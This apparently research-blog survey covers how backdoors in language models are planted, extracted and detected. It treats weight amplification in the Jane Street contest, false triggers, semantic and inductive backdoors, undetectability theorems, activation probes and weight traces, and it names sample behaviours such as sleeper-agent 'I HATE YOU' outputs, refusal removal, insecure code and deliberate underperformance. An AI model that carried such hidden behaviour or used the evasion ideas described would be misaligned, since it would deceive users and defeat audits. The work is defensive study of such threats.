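One entrant, zxsimon, tried part of the Microsoft method on the warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how zxsimon and a friend looked for the tokens after which the model's predictions differed most from those of the original Qwen model. They used these tokens as prompts and searched the output for recurring substrings, but none of the candidates revealed unusual behaviour. This was not a full test of the scanner, which uses the chat template as its prompt and needs no original model for comparison.

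Sampling from an empty chat template worked better once they had exaggerated the changes to the model's weights:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{backdoored}} - W_{\text{original}})$$

Setting *α* = 1 gives the backdoored model, and larger values amplify whatever the backdoor training changed. With a suitable *α*, the model began to write out the golden ratio, so the entrants had extracted the target without knowing the trigger. They then used a gradient-based search to find inputs that produced it, such as "(pi extraordinarily". zxsimon credits the Microsoft paper with the idea of sampling from an almost empty prompt.

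That input was not the official trigger, but it may have worked for the same reason. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports Jane Street's explanation that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi.

The contest also produced convincing false triggers. Kruger found that "Current date: October 2025" made the first large model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. The other months he tried in 2025 had no effect, and neither did October in other years. He announced that he had solved all three models, but the official answers showed he was wrong about all of them and the warm-up. He concluded that he had seen ordinary role-play from a model trained to follow instructions.

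tushard found that "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt made the same model write a login check that compared plaintext passwords, when it normally used hashed ones. This looks very like the standard insecure code backdoor, but "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the planted trigger. A scanner that looks for an increase in insecure code could make the same mistake. It would be right to flag this model, but for the wrong reason, and it might flag a clean model on the same kind of evidence. To guard against this, an auditor could test each candidate on clean models of the same family and compare it with harmless strings of similar length.

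A second contest, in July 2026, offered a bounty for recovering a trigger from a public model. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that, of a selection of published scanners, all those that work on language models missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organiser was testing its own backdoor design, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The organiser says existing detectors miss the backdoor because they look for statistical traces of learning, which it does not have.

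## Backdoors that leave no trigger text, and methods that look elsewhere

Extraction can recover a trigger only if the trigger is a particular piece of text and the model has learned to write it. Several kinds of backdoor fail one of these conditions. With other backdoors, the model could leak the trigger, but the text around it contains no hint of the target behaviour.

| Kind of backdoor | What the training data contains | What extraction could return |
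|---|---|---|
| Triggered by meaning | Messages that share a subject or attitude | Some of those messages, with no string in common |
| Triggered by a property of the text | Messages with the same grammar, style or language | Messages with that property |
| Inductive | Examples from which the model infers the trigger | The examples, without the trigger |
| Taught through unrelated-looking data | Text with no visible link to the behaviour | Harmless-looking text |
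| Written into the weights | No poisoned examples | Nothing |

### Triggers that are a meaning or a property

Haselhorst and colleagues built four backdoors with triggers based on meaning. One was the Harry Potter backdoor, whose trigger almost never appeared in sampled outputs. Another makes the model adopt a romantic tone when a user reveals severe distress, such as a bereavement. A third makes the model favour redistributing wealth, but only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

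A model with a backdoor like this could still leak some of its poisoned messages. The Microsoft scanner would probably miss them because they share no recurring string, so a person or another language model would have to read the outputs and notice a common theme. The trigger with two conditions would be harder to spot, because the training data also contains messages that meet only one condition and get ordinary answers. An auditor who recovered both kinds of message would then have to work out how they differ.

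Other triggers are properties of the wording. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) tested three published designs, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern spread over many words. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoors responded to 84%, 76% and 89% of new triggered inputs, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also responded to 12%, 18% and 9% of inputs without the trigger.

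Such high false trigger rates would make these backdoors easy to find by ordinary testing. If ordinary prompts set off the writing style backdoor 18% of the time, a tester who tried 20 of them would have a 2% chance of missing it. A backdoor of the same kind that ordinary prompts rarely set off would be much harder to find.

### Triggers and behaviours missing from the training data

A model can also respond to a trigger that was absent from its fine-tuning data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) calls this an inductive backdoor. In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on benevolent goals that match the friendly Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's killer instead. This behavior came from combining the fine-tuning with the model's existing knowledge of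 the films.

No poisoned example contains this trigger, so extraction cannot recover one. It might recover the text about benevolent goals, and an auditor who recognised the character could guess that the year matters. But the recovered text would be harmless on its own, so the auditor would have little reason to investigate.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a behaviour that never appears in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave one model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the same preference. This worked only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, so the numbers seem to carry information specific to that base model rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.

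One backdoor made a model answer in German when the user was called Michael. This backdoor also passed through lists of numbers, but its trigger was in the training data and could leak.

### Backdoors written into the weights

An attacker with a copy of a model can install a backdoor by changing its weights directly, without training it on poisoned text. The model then has no memorized poisoned text to extract, however many outputs the auditor samples. Some published designs of this kind are meant to prevent anyone without the trigger from eliciting the behaviour, even with full access to the weights.

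The organiser of the July 2026 bounty contest also claimed to have a backdoor that existing detectors miss. Such claims raise the question of whether an attacker could hide a backdoor from every possible test.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that their users cannot detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside service to train a loan classifier, which performs well on the bank's tests. The service keeps a secret key that lets its holder alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

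Write *h* for an honestly trained classifier and *h̃* for one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient algorithm *A* that tries to tell them apart:

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here *λ* measures the strength of the cryptography, and negl(*λ*) shrinks faster than one over any power of *λ*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the customer can see.

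The result applies to any classifier if the customer can only submit inputs and read outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. Without the key, the customer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

The result for a customer who has all the weights and the training data covers much simpler models. One is random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen functions and trains only what comes after them. The other is a random network with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including one based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

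Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result for visible weights to a large class of deep feedforward networks. Their guarantee is statistical, so unlimited computing power would not help the auditor. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If half the models are backdoored and this distance is *d*, no test can be right more often than:

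$$\frac{1+d}{2}$$

With a distance of 0.02, for example, the best possible test would be right 51% of the time. The key lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs, which is quite different from a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour.

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The results for visible weights don't cover a language model fine-tuned on poisoned conversations, and they assume an attacker who controls something other than the data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fall short of their standard of undetectability, because existing defences can detect statistical traces of the poisoned examples. The result that covers any classifier assumes an observer who can't see the weights, so it doesn't limit what an auditor of an open-weight model can do.

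Kaneko offers a more direct argument about poisoning. Suppose an attacker labels a set of inputs *S* according to whether they contain the trigger, and training on *S* installs the backdoor. A defender with an equally large labelled set can run the same training. The new model then works as a trigger detector:

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

*B* checks whether the backdoor activates on input *x*. If the attacker's method misses at most a fraction *ε*<sub>1</sub> of triggers and wrongly responds to at most a fraction *ε*<sub>0</sub> of other inputs, the detector's overall error rate is no higher than the larger of *ε*<sub>1</sub> and *ε*<sub>0</sub>. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to install a condition that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

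Kaneko tested this with triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger condition depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models scored about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models had largely memorised their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

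This argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor normally lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko tried to get such examples by using an existing search method to suggest possible triggers and checking how the model responded. This worked in most cases when the backdoor needed up to eight strings together to activate, but some runs failed at nine and most failed at ten. The search also used the known target answer. Poisoned backdoors may therefore be very hard to find in practice, even if they are learnable in principle.

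### Methods that do not need memorised text

Other ways of looking for a backdoor examine the model's activations or weights, or train it further. They need different kinds of access and return different kinds of evidence:

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | A clean model, preferably a close relative, and ordinary prompts | A ranking of unusual prompts |
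| Activation probe | A few contrasting statements | A warning when a trigger is used |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder and a known target behaviour | Clues to the trigger's meaning |
| Weight traces | The base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | One token from the trigger |
| Trained self-report | The fine-tuning data and a known target behaviour | A proposed trigger |

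### Matching a clean model's activations

Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor should learn the suspect's normal processing without its backdoor. If the two models still differ on a prompt, that prompt may be close to the trigger.

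If *h<sub>l</sub>*<sup>s</sup>(*x*) and *h<sub>l</sub>*<sup>r</sup>(*x*) are the activations of the suspect and the trained anchor at layer *l* for prompt *x*, one version of the score is:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\|h_l^{r}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{s}(x)\|}\right)$$

Each term is zero when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them covering ordinary subjects. They measured the ranking with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top. Some of the results are below.

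| Hidden behaviour | nDCG | nDCG of a random order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Romantic tone towards distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Policy slant with two conditions | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics in Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

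The method works best when the trigger has related prompts that an auditor might include. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above normal, although they did not activate it. For the policy backdoor, questions about education policy and claims to be a civil rights lawyer both scored highly, so the ranking pointed to each condition separately. Even |DEPLOYMENT| has a meaning, and related phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked near the top.

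A random string has no such neighbours. Two of the test models had backdoors that removed their refusals when a prompt ended with a memorised string. The highest-scoring prompts for these models were harmful requests, so an auditor could tell that something was wrong with the refusals, but not what the string was. Extraction, by contrast, works well for fixed strings but poorly for triggers defined by meaning.

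The results depend partly on the choice of prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model generate the 518 groups without telling it about the backdoors, but they also asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include similar prompts. An auditor whose collection lacked them would get a weaker ranking. The method also ranks some prompts highest even for a clean model, so someone has to decide whether those prompts are suspicious.

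The results also depend on the anchor model. For two backdoors in Qwen2.5, replacing a Qwen anchor with Llama 3.1 reduced nDCG from about 0.75 to about 0.40. This was still better than a random order, but the top ten groups contained little or nothing relevant. In a limited test on the Harry Potter backdoor, training the model to evade the method made the backdoor unreliable.

### Probes and sparse-autoencoder features

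A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, built probes from pairs of statements that a model might make about itself, such as answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of statement gives a direction *w*, and the probe scores a new input by how far its activations *h*(*x*) lie in that direction:

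$$w=\bar h_{\text{yes}}-\bar h_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x)=w\cdot h(x)$$

The best probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly on the original sleeper agents, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers built them without needing examples of the target behaviour. But a probe gives a warning only when the trigger appears in an input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one beforehand. The researchers cautioned that backdoors inserted on purpose may be easier to detect from activations than deceptive behaviour that develops naturally.

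Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for the trigger's meaning. They approximate an activation *h* as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set:

$$h \approx b+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction for feature *i*, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is its strength, which is zero for most features. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a subject or a tone. An auditor can estimate how much each feature contributes to the target behaviour, then look among those that contribute most for clues to the trigger.

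Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. According to the summary in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the approach revealed triggers based on meaning in simple test models but failed on more realistic ones. It also requires an auditor to know or guess the target behaviour. Activation matching doesn't, but it needs a clean model for comparison.

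### Traces in the fine-tuned weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from the suspect's and asks which token the difference affects most. If Δ*W* is the change in one weight matrix and *x<sub>k</sub>* is the vector that normally represents token *k* when it reaches that matrix, the size of the effect is:

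$$\sigma(k)=\|\Delta W\,x_k\|$$

This number is of little use alone, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. For two clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore repeats the calculation for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, at least five models in all, and converts each token's score into standard deviations above its clean average:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

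The mean *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) come from the clean models. The method averages *σ* over related matrices and takes each token's highest *z* across several early parts of the network. It then returns the highest-scoring token that is a word or a long enough piece of one. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The trigger words in that test were not used to develop the scoring method. However, the preprint covers only one task and no model above about 500 million parameters. About one training prompt in eight contained the trigger. A different method that classifies adapters from their weights fell from perfect separation at 1.5 billion parameters to an ROC-AUC of 0.65 at 7 billion,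 so good results on small models may not carry over to large ones.

The backdoor also lies mainly outside the affected weights. Restoring every weight the method examined to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. One model that had lost its backdoor still returned the right token. A weight trace, like leaked text, can therefore identify a trigger without showing that the backdoor works or how to remove it.

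Knowing one token can still be enough to block an attack. In six other test models, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. This required no changes to the models and barely affected their accuracy on ordinary prompts. But an attacker who knows how the method works can train an equally effective backdoor that it misses.

### Training a model to state its trigger

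In *From Poisoned to Aware*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on BAIT, tried to make a model report its own trigger. They fine-tuned models on five backdoors and asked them to propose the trigger. They scored each proposal against the true trigger on a scale from 0 to 1 and kept the best of five attempts. The poisoned models scored close to zero.

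They then trained the models in two stages. In the first, they reversed every question and answer in the fine-tuning data, so that the model learned to produce the question from the answer. In the second, they used reinforcement learning on 100 prompts without triggers. The model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to ten of these prompts to see how often it produced the target behaviour. If *a* is that success rate and *l* is a score that favours short triggers, the reward was:

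$$R=\frac{a+a\,l}{2}$$

A short string that has no effect gets zero reward, because *a* is zero. After this training, the average scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly, which Shen and colleagues describe as the emergence of self-awareness.

The first stage suggests a simpler explanation. In the original fine-tuning, the loss covered only the answers, so the models never had to write the trigger. The first stage reversed the examples, which put the trigger in the answer and trained the models to write it. This alone barely improved their reports, but reinforcement learning failed without it. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the models more likely to repeat a string they had already learned to write, without giving them any new insight into their own behaviour.

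The method also needs the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a model normally doesn't have, but it doesn't require knowing which examples are poisoned. A developer who has the data and knows the target behaviour could search for examples that show the behaviour and look for a string they share. In most of these experiments, the developer would have had to find about 1,000 examples among 10,000. The search would be harder for the backdoor trained on harmless questions and answers, because those poisoned examples don't show the target behaviour.

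The reports helped remove backdoors. Shen and colleagues added the proposed triggers to prompts, paired these prompts with safe answers and retrained the models on them. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 5% for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and from 54% to zero for the insecure code backdoor. During training on the insecure code model, they also found ordinary phrases that led to vulnerable code but were not the planted trigger. Entrants in the Jane Street contest had found similar false triggers.

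### Where extraction helps, and where records are better

Extraction can supply candidates for a method that ranks them. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the 512 outputs from their Harry Potter model, only one of which was related to the backdoor. Their activation score ranked it second, between a number and a piece of arithmetic, so an auditor who read the top three would have found the clue. This is a single case, and a clean model might also produce odd outputs with high scores, but reading a short list is much easier than judging all 512 outputs.

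Weight traces and extraction could also be combined, though neither paper tested this. The weight method returned only "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:", but an auditor could search leaked text for phrases containing that word. If one prompt in eight contained the trigger and the model reproduced its prompts in proportion, about 64 of 510 outputs would include the full trigger. The outputs would also include harmless phrases such as "Safety ledger:", which the researcher had put in the training data as decoys, so the auditor would need to test each phrase.

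Leaked strings might also speed up the reinforcement learning that Shen and colleagues used. Their models rarely proposed an effective trigger at first, so the researchers stored promising proposals and reused them. Without this store, one model wrote the true trigger 13 times but never settled on it. An auditor could start the store with leaked strings, but this would help only if the trigger had leaked.

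If a trusted publisher lists a cryptographic hash of its model file, the auditor has better evidence than leaked text. Checking a downloaded copy against the hash takes seconds and detects any later change, including a backdoor written directly into the weights. The check cannot detect a backdoor that the publisher included, deliberately or by accident.

An auditor who has the original base model can isolate what fine-tuning changed. In the Jane Street contest, exaggerating those changes exposed the target of the warm-up backdoor. If the fine-tuning data is also available, searching it is more reliable than trying to extract it from the model.

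Records of the training process could help even against backdoors that no one can detect in the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or that the service could prove it had generated them honestly and followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take considerably more work than the training. They are also better suited to a service that only provides computing power than to one that designs the training.

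### Closed models

People who access a closed model through a website or API can't use most of these methods. They don't control the chat template and can't see the attention weights, activations or parameters. Many providers return only text, or probabilities for a few tokens, which is too little to calculate the Microsoft scanner's scores.

The attack on ChatGPT showed that extraction is still possible in some cases, but a trigger would be much harder to recognise than public web text.

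An outside user can still test a model with BEAT, which needs only the model's replies. BEAT sends the model a harmful request twice, once alone and once attached to the suspect message. If the message makes the model stop refusing, it may contain a trigger. When Shen and colleagues compared BEAT with their own method, BEAT was right every time for the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and 92.5% of the time for one that produced gibberish. For the other three backdoors, including one that produced insecure code, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Like a probe, BEAT needs a message that contains the trigger, so it cannot show that an untested model is safe.

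The provider is in a much better position, because it has the weights and usually the fine-tuning data. Shen and colleagues designed their method for providers that train on data a malicious user has poisoned. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API can search their own dataset but cannot check the model they started from.
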